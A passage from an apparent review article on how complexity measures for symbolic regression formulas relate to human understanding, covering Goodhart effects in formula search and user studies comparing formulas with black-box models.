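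MacHaffie and colleagues tried four measures for such systems. The best one adds the number of intermediate expressions to the number of terms in the longest line. It gives the system a score of 5 + 3 = 8 and the single expression a score of 19. Splitting an expression lowers the score if it removes more terms from the longest line than it adds lines. The measure correlated at 0.96 with the preferences used to select it, but they do not say how many examples they used to calculate the correlation.

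For single expressions, the best of seven measures was the number of terms, without exponents. This supports counting as a measure of complexity, at least for algebra without sines or logarithms. The students also strongly preferred factored expressions to expanded ones, which often agrees with counting, since 2(x + y) is shorter than 2x + 2y. The questions about nesting gave no clear result, so the study doesn't show whether nested functions are harder.

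This is useful evidence about layout, since the sample was fairly large and the preference was clear, at 71 to 23 per cent. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the students only said what they preferred. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues on written rules, people answered more slowly from rules with named intermediate concepts than from rules with those concepts spelled out. The students who preferred four short lines might also have needed more time to work out an answer from them.

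## What happens when a search minimises the measure?

The participants in these studies judged formulas that someone had already picked, whereas a search uses a complexity measure to select a few formulas from many thousands of candidates. A measure that predicts difficulty fairly well among ordinary formulas can predict it badly among the ones that survive this selection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

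Short textbook formulas are often clear partly because of how people write them. A physicist seldom puts a sine inside an exponential unless the problem requires it, so a short formula usually describes a simple relationship. A search program can put any function inside any other, and each function adds only one node.

Most short formulas a search can build contain functions such as sine or logarithm. Five variables, four arithmetic operators and four functions (sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm) can form about 1.56 million trees with seven nodes, even without constants. Of these, 200,000, or 13 per cent, use arithmetic alone. If the search keeps the seven-node tree that fits best, that tree may well contain a sine even when nothing in the data oscillates. Yu and colleagues write of length that search programs "often exploit this metric" to find formulas that are compact and accurate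 but make no physical sense.

### Size against the survey-based score

In 2020, Virgolin and colleagues compared two versions of the same genetic search. The first goal in both was accuracy, and the second was a low node count in one version and a good score on the measure fitted to the 334-person quiz in the other. Each version ran 50 times on each of 13 datasets, five artificial and eight real. Each run evolved 1,000 formulas over 100 generations, and no formula could exceed 100 nodes.

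The table shows medians for formulas near the accurate end of the Pareto front. Errors are measured on new data and scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1. The penalty is the number of points a formula loses on the survey-based score, so a lower penalty is meant to indicate a formula that is easier to understand.

| Dataset | Second goal | Error | Nodes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
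| Heating needs of buildings | Size | 0.132 | 8 | 14.5 |
| | Survey-based score | 0.085 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Cooling needs of buildings | Size | 0.145 | 7 | 14.5 |
| | Survey-based score | 0.108 | 15 | 7.3 |
| Boston house prices | Size | 0.338 | 4 | 7.4 |
| | Survey-based score | 0.287 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Airfoil noise | Size | 0.586 | 5 | 2.3 |
| | Survey-based score | 0.519 | 13 | 5.5 |

Minimising size gave shorter formulas on all 13 datasets, but on nine of them, including the first three in the table, the shorter formula had the higher penalty. Seven nodes of pure arithmetic add only 2.9 points, so most of the cooling formula's 14.5 points must come from functions and their nesting. On the other four datasets, the size search returned formulas of only three to five nodes, which were easier by the survey-based score too, but less accurate.

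At this end of the front, the survey-based score led to a lower median error on 12 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Further along, it did not always lead to a lower error. In the middle of the front for the yacht data, the size search had an error of 0.018 with four nodes, while the search using the survey-based score had an error of 0.024 with nine.

These comparisons match formulas by their position on the front, not by their length, and longer formulas can usually fit better. But length doesn't explain the whole difference. For heating, the median formula halfway along the survey-based front has seven nodes, an error of 0.098 and a penalty of 2.9. The median formula a quarter of the way along the size front also has seven nodes, but an error of 0.141 and a penalty of 13.5. The size search missed seven-node formulas that were both more accurate and simpler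 in their operations. Some of its nested functions appeared because the search got stuck, rather than because short formulas need them.

### Two formulas for heating a building

Virgolin and colleagues print some formulas from the first run on each of three datasets. The most accurate ones for heating were:

- with size as the goal: e^(e^(sin x₅)) − (sin(cos x₄) + x₁ − x₇)
- with the survey-based score: 0.017 × (x₁x₃ + x₃ + x₇ + 1.89 / (x₅ / 1.617))

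The formula from the size search has 12 nodes and five functions, and loses 36.9 points. The other formula has 15 nodes, uses only arithmetic and loses 6.5 points.

Some of those 15 nodes are unnecessary. The program multiplies every formula by a best-fitting number and adds another, without counting either towards its size, so the factor 0.017 has no effect on the predictions. The last term is just 3.06 / x₅. Without this clutter, the arithmetic formula has 11 nodes, one fewer than the formula from the search that was supposed to minimise size. (Anyone who wants to use either formula also needs the two uncounted numbers, which add four nodes.)

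The variable x₅ is the height of the building, which has only two values in this dataset, and the program standardises them to −1 and 1. Any function of x₅ therefore takes only two values, and e^(e^(sin x₅)) has the same effect as 4.3 × x₅ plus a constant. The double exponential doesn't describe how heating depends on height, and multiplying by 4.3 would have used one fewer node.

The arithmetic formula can mislead a reader here too. The term 3.06 / x₅ looks like an inverse relationship, but when x₅ is −1 or 1, it equals 3.06 × x₅. A reader could calculate with this formula easily and still draw the wrong conclusion about tall buildings. The survey-based score can't detect this, because it counts operations and doesn't use the data.

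Virgolin and colleagues inspected the formulas themselves and judged the most complex ones from the survey-based search to be easier to interpret than those from the size search, or about as easy. Many readers would probably agree about the heating formulas, but the researchers did not ask any. The lower penalties don't show that the formulas are easier to interpret either, because one of the two searches was designed to lower them.

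### Why a finer score can improve the fit

The survey-based score was meant to help readers, and Virgolin and colleagues attribute its effect on accuracy to greater diversity among the candidate formulas. Under node counting, x + y + z and sin(x) + sin(y) both have five nodes, so the less accurate one is dominated and likely to disappear. Under the survey-based score, x + y + z loses 2.0 points and sin(x) + sin(y) loses 9.3. If sin(x) + sin(y) fits better, neither formula dominates the other and both can survive. A more varied population gives the search more material to recombine and makes it less likely to settle early on a mediocre solution.

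The sizes of the Pareto fronts support this. The median front was larger with the survey-based score on 11 datasets and equally large on the other two. For the yacht data, the median front had nine formulas instead of two.

Virgolin and colleagues did not test the explanation separately. One test would be to run the search with a score whose weights are random but equally fine-grained. If accuracy improved just as much, the gain would have nothing to do with what people find easy. The better fit is a good reason to use the survey-based score in a search, but it isn't evidence that the score measures understanding.

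### Eight measures on six datasets

Brotto Rebuli and colleagues tried a wider range of measures. They ran a genetic search with accuracy alone, then with accuracy and each of eight measures in turn: depth, size, the subtree sum, the survey-based score, and the numbers of distinct variables, operators, non-arithmetic operators and consecutive non-arithmetic operators. One further version combined size with the number of distinct variables, and another used the four ingredients of the survey-based score as separate goals. They ran each version 30 times on each of six real datasets.

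For each version and dataset, they examined the formula with the lowest error on the training data. In six cases, this formula contained no input variable at all:

| Dataset | Measures that led to a formula without inputs |
|---|---|
| Cooling needs | Size with distinct variables |
| Heating needs | Survey-based score; size with distinct variables |
| Airfoil noise | Size; subtree sum; size with distinct variables |

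A formula without inputs always gives the same answer. It is as easy to read as a formula can be, but it doesn't show how the inputs affect the output.

The way the program chose parents helps to explain this result. It compared formulas in pairs, first on accuracy and then on complexity, so a constant that passed the accuracy comparison was hard to beat on complexity. The program could also only use constants between −1 and 1, which made some datasets harder to fit. The airfoil noise averages 124.8, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A search can get close to that average with three nodes, for example 0.998 / 0.008, and the typical error is then about 6.9. On these data, the mean training error was 9.64 for searches that minimised size and 15.63 for those that minimised the subtree sum, both worse than the error from a good constant.

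The survey-based score also did badly here. For heating, the formulas it produced had a mean error of 10.12 on new data, about the same as always predicting the average. In the 2020 experiments, formulas found with the same score had a typical error of about 2.9 on the same data, near the accurate end of the front. A measure that works well in one program can produce useless formulas in another. The difference must come from the rest of the search, such as how it weighs the two goals and whether it rescales the formulas.

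Searches that minimised only the number of non-arithmetic operators, or only the number of consecutive ones, failed in the opposite way. Their best formulas were all too big for Brotto Rebuli and colleagues to analyse. Both measures ignore arithmetic, so a tree of the maximum depth, 7, could have 255 nodes and still score zero if its only operators were additions and multiplications. The formulas from these searches fitted the training data about as well as those from the search for accuracy alone, and on two datasets they fitted better. But on the Boston data, the formulas from the searches that minimised non-arithmetic operators had a mean error of 3.19 in training and 221 on new data, which suggests that at least one of them made very large errors on the new data.

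In the quiz with 334 people, the number of functions was a reasonable sign of difficulty, but the quiz formulas were too small to contain hundreds of additions. When a search can lengthen a formula without adding functions, that number no longer distinguishes a readable formula from an unreadable one.

Brotto Rebuli and colleagues considered the combinations most promising. They picked the most interpretable formula for each dataset, with ties on two. The version with the four separate ingredients came first or tied for first on four datasets, the operator count on three, and size with distinct variables on one. When the ingredients are separate goals, the search tries to reduce each one, whereas in a single score, shortness can offset a nested function. The researchers could not tell whether this explained the result or whether the single score needs better weights.

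Not every combination of measures works, either. Combining size with the number of distinct variables tied for first place on the Boston data, but it also produced three of the six formulas without inputs. Minimising the number of distinct variables favours formulas that use fewer inputs, including constants, which use none.

The researchers chose the winners themselves, looking for small formulas with simple operations, a low training error and variables that other good formulas also used. These criteria are sensible, but they partly repeat the measures under test. A search that limits size and functions will tend to do well with judges who look for small formulas without trigonometry.

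### Adding rounding error to the search

Yu and colleagues added EIC, their measure of how strongly a formula amplifies rounding error, to two search methods. One was genetic programming. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which modifies formulas step by step and spends more time on lines of modification that have worked well so far. Both methods tried to maximise

0.999^length / (1 + error) − α × EIC

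where the error is a share of the variation in the data. They set α to 0.002 for genetic programming and 0.01 for tree search. If a formula has about 20 nodes and fits almost perfectly, one more node costs about 0.001. Lowering EIC by 1 is therefore worth about two nodes in genetic programming and ten in tree search.

They tested both methods on 133 SRBench problems with a known formula and 122 without one, with ten runs per problem and a limit of four hours per run. The table gives the results without and with EIC. For problems with a known formula, accuracy is the share of results with an R² above 0.99 on data without added noise. For the others, it is the mean R².

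| Method | Known formula? | Accuracy | Length | EIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Yes | 72.2% → 72.9% | 34.6 → 32.5 | 2.37 → 2.14 |
| Tree search | Yes | 69.2% → 71.1% | 17.7 → 17.6 | 1.19 → 1.00 |
| Genetic programming | No | 0.688 → 0.643 | 34.8 → 27.5 | 2.45 → 2.20 |
| Tree search | No | 0.604 → 0.623 | 35.9 → 33.9 | 2.46 → 1.95 |

For problems with a known formula, EIC changed the accuracy and length of both methods' results by less than the margins of error in Yu and colleagues' tables. These changes moved both methods from the second tier to the first in a ranking by accuracy and length, which Yu and colleagues emphasise. When they added the most noise to the data, both methods were slightly less accurate with EIC.

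Genetic programming lost accuracy on the problems without a known formula, while its formulas became about 21 per cent shorter (the paper prints 26). Yu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary search uses unstable structures, such as high-degree polynomials, to approximate almost any curve, and that using EIC sacrifices this meaningless accuracy by design. The shorter formulas may also just have had less capacity to fit the data. A comparison at equal length would help separate these explanations. The margins of error for the two R² values overlap, so the loss may partly be chance.

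EIC fell in all four comparisons, as expected, since the searches were minimising it. It stayed around 2 on the problems without a known formula, whereas known physical laws typically have values below 1.

A search could also lower EIC without making a formula clearer. EIC barely penalises nested sines when the input lies between 0 and 1, and each sine adds only one node. With a much larger weight on EIC, a search might produce formulas that are stable and short but still very hard to follow. The small weights that Yu and colleagues chose make this less likely but also limit how much EIC can improve.

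Yu and colleagues report that adding an unrelated complexity measure does not improve a search the way adding EIC does. This suggests that EIC contributes something specific, but it doesn't refute the diversity explanation for the survey-based score. In these experiments, EIC was a penalty within a single total score, so it did not let more formulas coexist on a front, as a separate goal would.

### The missing comparison by readers

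None of these researchers asked independent readers to compare formulas from the same search with and without the new measure. The closest evidence comes from the 108 volunteers who preferred formulas with a low EIC. In an earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues describe the pairs shown to these volunteers as formulas from the tree search with EIC set against formulas from PySR. In the final version, they describe the formulas as coming from a pool produced by many search methods. In both versions, the pairs were extreme cases rather than a typical sample of what each search produces.

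The students who used ML-PIE compared their own personalised formulas with those from the size-based and survey-based searches, but they didn't compare the two searches' formulas directly. Researchers could do this with a quiz on formulas drawn at random from both searches and matched only by accuracy. For the heating data, participants could calculate an output and also say what happens when the building is taller, because the arithmetic formula is easy to calculate but makes the effect of height hard to see.

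## Are short formulas easier to understand than black-box models?

A neural network is also a formula. The observation by Kacprzyk and van der Schaar that a network with sigmoid units is a closed-form expression holds for networks of any size, and a small one is easy to write out. With two inputs and three hidden units (the units between the inputs and the output), the network is

y = v₁σ(a₁x₁ + b₁x₂ + c₁) + v₂σ(a₂x₁ + b₂x₂ + c₂) + v₃σ(a₃x₁ + b₃x₂ + c₃) + d

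where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid and all letters except y, x₁ and x₂ stand for fitted numbers. If σ counts as one function, this formula has 40 nodes. It contains only three non-arithmetic functions, and none of them is applied directly to another. On the survey-based score it would lose 28.7 points, fewer than the 36.9 lost by the 12-node heating formula with the double exponential. The quiz contained no sigmoids and no formulas this long, so the comparison is an extrapolation, but it shows that no sharp line separates networks from other formulas.

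Networks in practical use are much larger. With three inputs and 100 hidden units, the formula has 1,701 nodes. A second layer of 100 units raises this to about 170,000, because an expression tree repeats the whole first layer for every unit in the second. A network is therefore a black box because of its size and structure, and a long enough formula may be no easier to understand than a model whose formula is hidden.

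### Showing and hiding the same model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied length and visibility separately. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The shorter version of the model used two inputs:

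price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

This formula has nine nodes and the same shape as formula B, 2x + 3y + z. The longer version kept its three numbers and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, for a total of 33 nodes. Some participants saw the numbers inside the model, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two versions' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for all but one apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

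The first experiment split 1,250 participants into the four groups and a fifth group that had no model, with about 250 people in each. They practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants.

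People who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions best. The table shows how much larger the average error was in the other groups, in standard deviations, as calculated from the published test statistics:

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | 0 | 0 |
| Two inputs, hidden | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Eight inputs, hidden | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eight inputs, visible | 1.1 | 1.2 |

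Showing people the short formula helped them a lot, but those shown the long one did slightly worse than people who saw no formula. The long formula requires eight multiplications for every apartment, whereas people who saw no formula could estimate from the examples they had seen. A formula can thus lose its advantage at 33 nodes, even if it contains only arithmetic.

The experiments don't show at what length between 9 and 33 nodes this happens. Length may not be the only reason. The longer model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with other inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the negative weight confused some people.

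### Following the model and noticing its mistakes

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model did to theirs (p = 0.5). Participants would have done better, on average, to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it, and a reader who understands a model might be expected to follow it when it is right. The first experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

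In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before learning that there was a model, and could revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers then calculated the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the model's prediction as a share of the gap between that prediction and their first estimate. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes the estimate to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one.

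Overall, people followed the two visible models slightly less closely than the two hidden ones in the first experiment and slightly more closely in the third, by about 0.15 standard deviations each time. Visibility does not seem to have a consistent effect on how far people trust a model in practice. The trust they report can differ from how they act. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely.

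To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers used apartments that the model overpriced because it gave bathrooms a large weight. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People with any of the models estimated this price less accurately than people without one. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the model corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

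This gap did not appear in the third experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants had looked at each apartment on its own before any formula appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing the odd number of bathrooms. When they gave their final answer, they also had their own first guess in front of them rather than a guess at the model's prediction.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction. The gap reappeared, at about a third of a standard deviation, so the guessing can't be the whole explanation. Other participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this warning, the gap disappeared for one odd apartment and shrank by about half for another, where it was no longer statistically significant. This supports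 the view that the numbers in the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

### Why seeing the formula helped with only one task

The visible two-input formula gives people the weights they need to calculate the model's output. It doesn't show how accurate the model is compared with their own judgement, which they need to know to decide whether to follow it. Every group saw the same evidence of the model's accuracy in the practice round.

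To notice a mistake, a person has to see that the apartment is unusual and that the formula does not account for this. The second step is easy when the formula is visible, because each bathroom adds $350,000 however few bedrooms there are. The researchers used the visible weights to design apartments that the model would misprice, but they were looking for weaknesses, while the participants were trying to estimate prices. A readable formula therefore helps someone checking the model find a fault, but does not alert someone who is just using it.

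The participants were laypeople, and the "black box" was a hidden linear model. Ten examples give a fair idea of how such a model behaves, but a large network may behave in ways that nobody could guess from so few. So the advantage of a short formula over a real black box could be greater than in these experiments.

### Running a neural network by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to work through a neural network themselves. They recruited 1,000 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on artificial data with two, three or five inputs. All three models had yes-or-no outputs.

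Logistic regression is a short formula that adds up the weighted inputs and a constant, applies a sigmoid to the total, and predicts yes if the result is at least 0.5. The participants got a worksheet with a blank for every multiplication and sum, so they did not have to read it as a formula. The worksheet for the network repeated these steps for each unit, with a simpler function that replaces negative totals with zero.

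Participants first worked out the model's answer for one set of inputs. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Someone guessing would have a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right and about a 25 per cent chance of getting both right.

| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
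|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the first question, people did about as well with the network as with the logistic regression, and the difference was not significant. Given enough guidance, many people can calculate the output of a tiny network. On the second question, they did worse with the network than with the logistic regression, and no better than guessing.

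The worksheets suggest why. In the printed logistic regression, the first input has a weight of 0.2, so lowering it by 4 lowers the total by 0.8, and a reader only has to check whether that takes the total below zero. In the printed network, a similar change affects three units, which feed three more with totals of −0.83, −221 and −85. The change is much too small to make any of these totals positive, so the answer stays the same, but a reader has to trace the effect through both layers to see this. (The article describes a network with one hidden layer, but the printed worksheet has two.) Participants also saw their own earlier calculations, so mistakes on the first question may have carried over to the second.

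In these results, the logistic regression ranked between the tree and the network. People probably did best with the tree because, unlike a formula, it let them skip the branches that didn't apply.

### Counting operations instead of symbols

Slack and colleagues also tested a complexity measure that applies to all three types of model, the number of operations a computer performs to produce one answer. In a decision tree, this number depends on the input. In one of their example trees, an input that ends five levels down takes 17 operations and one that ends ten levels down takes 32.

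The more operations a model needed, the longer people took. They took noticeably longer with the network than with the other models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. As in the decision-set experiments, the evidence on accuracy was weaker. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks.

The article's summary nevertheless states that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises. That is true across all the models, but the networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so people may have done worse on them because there was more to calculate or because the steps were arranged in layers. Slack and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, but only the networks were that large. Testing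 people on an unlayered formula with as many operations as a network would help to separate the two explanations.

### Explanations compared with the true equation

Black-box models often come with explanations calculated by another program. A common kind, feature importance, scores each input by its influence on the prediction. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, tested whether such explanations are more faithful when the model is a formula, but their study had no human participants.

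They trained ten regression methods on data from the 100 physics equations of the Feynman set, with 1,000 data points per equation. Two were symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA. ITEA restricts its formulas to weighted sums in which each term is a function, such as a cosine, of a product of powers. The others included linear regression, a single decision tree, a neural network and two large ensembles of trees.

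The researchers then applied the same explanation method to each trained model and to the true equation. For the torque equation, τ = rF sin θ, one method would calculate how fast the torque changes with the force F. The true equation gives r sin θ. If the model's explanation gives a different value, that explanation misrepresents the physics.

They compared the explanations using cosine similarity and a normalised error. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 if they are proportional. The normalised error also takes account of size, and is 0 if the lists are identical. If the true importances are 2 and 1 and the model's are 4 and 2, the cosine similarity is 1 but the normalised error is 10.

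Explanations of the symbolic models had the smallest errors for every explanation method except LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one data point. Cosine similarity was much less informative. For importances averaged over a whole dataset, SHAP scored 0.99 on the single decision tree and 1.00 on the other nine kinds of model, including linear regression, which was among the least accurate models. Random importances scored around 0.85, because averaged importances are mostly positive and any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly similar directions.

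The benchmark is good evidence that a formula fitted to data from a physical law can reproduce how the law responds to its inputs. The data favour the formulas, though, because a short equation generated every dataset. At least one of the two programs recovered the exact equation in about 42 per cent of cases. Tree ensembles are at a disadvantage because their predictions change in steps, so explanations based on slopes work poorly for them.

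Three of four harder problems gave a different result. One has the true formula 6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³), which has ten nodes, and four more inputs that have no effect. No method found it. One of ITEA's attempts was a sum of nine cosines that used all five inputs, with terms such as

−0.308 cos(xw⁴ / (yz³v⁴))

A reader can see every symbol in this formula but would wrongly conclude from it that four irrelevant inputs matter. Even a formula that predicts well can give incorrect explanations. On the fourth problem, ITEA's formulas predicted almost perfectly, but the SHAP explanations for individual points had a median cosine similarity of −0.61 with the true ones.

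The benchmark can't show whether people understand the formulas, because it compares lists of numbers produced by explanation programs, and these can be correct even if no one has read the formula. Many of the formulas were also long, with a median of 50 nodes for Operon and 100 for ITEA. In the memory test, people could almost never reproduce expressions of 16 to 19 symbols. Aldeia and de França classify symbolic regression as a "gray-box" method, between linear models and neural networks.

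### What a short formula costs in accuracy

Using a short formula doesn't reduce accuracy if the relationship in the data can be written as one and the search finds it. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on noise-free data from nine physics equations. Its R² ranged from 0.981 to 0.999, whereas the correct equation would score 1. On the Feynman set, Operon and ITEA were also more accurate than any black-box model Aldeia and de França tried.

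Insisting on a short formula can make the fit much worse when no short formula suits the data. On the aluminium curve, a formula of size 10 leaves 23 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 3 per cent for one of size 18.

Data without a known equation give a better idea of how much accuracy is usually lost by using a formula instead of a black-box model. In *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025) compared formulas with other transparent models and black-box models on 122 noisy datasets, some real and some artificial. The models predict a chosen point in the range of likely outcomes instead of the average, for example the fuel consumption that 90 per cent of similar flights stay below. They report that the formulas predicted better than the other transparent models and about as well as a strong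 black-box model.

This suggests that the loss in accuracy is often small, but the finding does not apply to formulas of a fixed length, because the method chooses a formula at the "elbow" of the Pareto front, the point after which more complexity brings little improvement. A difficult dataset can therefore lead to a long formula. Complexity is a weighted count in which a plus sign counts as 1, a sine as 3 and an exponential as 4. Formula A, sin(sin(x)), scores 7 and formula B scores 9, so formula A is also simpler by this measure.

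*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers more real data, with 137 regression datasets. It leaves out artificial datasets because many are generated from exact physics equations, which could favour methods that search for such equations. Symbolic regression was still one of the two leading regression methods, along with explainable boosting machines, which add up one learned curve per input and sometimes a few for pairs of inputs. But all 16 methods in the study count as interpretable, so the results show how formulas compare with other readable models, not how much accuracy they lose compared with black boxes. The study's "interpretability tax" is extra training time, not lost accuracy.

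### Formulas against explained black boxes

In October 2026, *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* presented symbolic regression to doctors as a way to get models that are both accurate and readable. An obvious way to test readability is to give some people a formula and others a black-box model with an explanation, then ask both groups the same questions. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with formulas found by symbolic regression.

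*Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations* (2025) argues for models built from symbolic expressions because LIME and SHAP often give inconsistent explanations. This is an argument about reliability, and a consistent explanation can still be hard to follow.

In an earlier study, *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), 23 volunteers who had or were studying for doctorates judged equations that search programs had found for 24 problems. Their judgements agreed better with edit distance, which measures how much one would have to change an equation's tree to get the true equation, than with R². People who know the field evidently care about an equation's form as well as its fit. But the study compared formulas only with other formulas, so it doesn't show that these people would understand a formula better than an explained black box.

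Studies of black-box models tend to test other kinds of explanation. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compares feature importances, rules and counterfactuals (what would have to change for the model to give a different answer). *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared a medical AI system with and without explanations. With explanations, users reported more confidence (9.1 on average, against 7.8 without) and found the predictions easier to check.

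Greater confidence helps only if the model is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues on more than 1,500 people. In that experiment, explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, even when the decisions were wrong. The apartment experiments found a similar problem with a nine-node formula, so we can't assume that formulas avoid it.

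The recent study closest to the missing comparison is *Comparables XAI* (2026), in which people estimated house prices, salaries and energy consumption. Some of the explanations started from similar cases and adjusted their values with factors from a linear regression. Among participants who thought aloud as they worked, one found the regression "quite reasonable", while some less technical participants struggled to make sense of its factors. People with a background in real estate found adjusting the prices of similar houses familiar, and one compared the task to her daily work.
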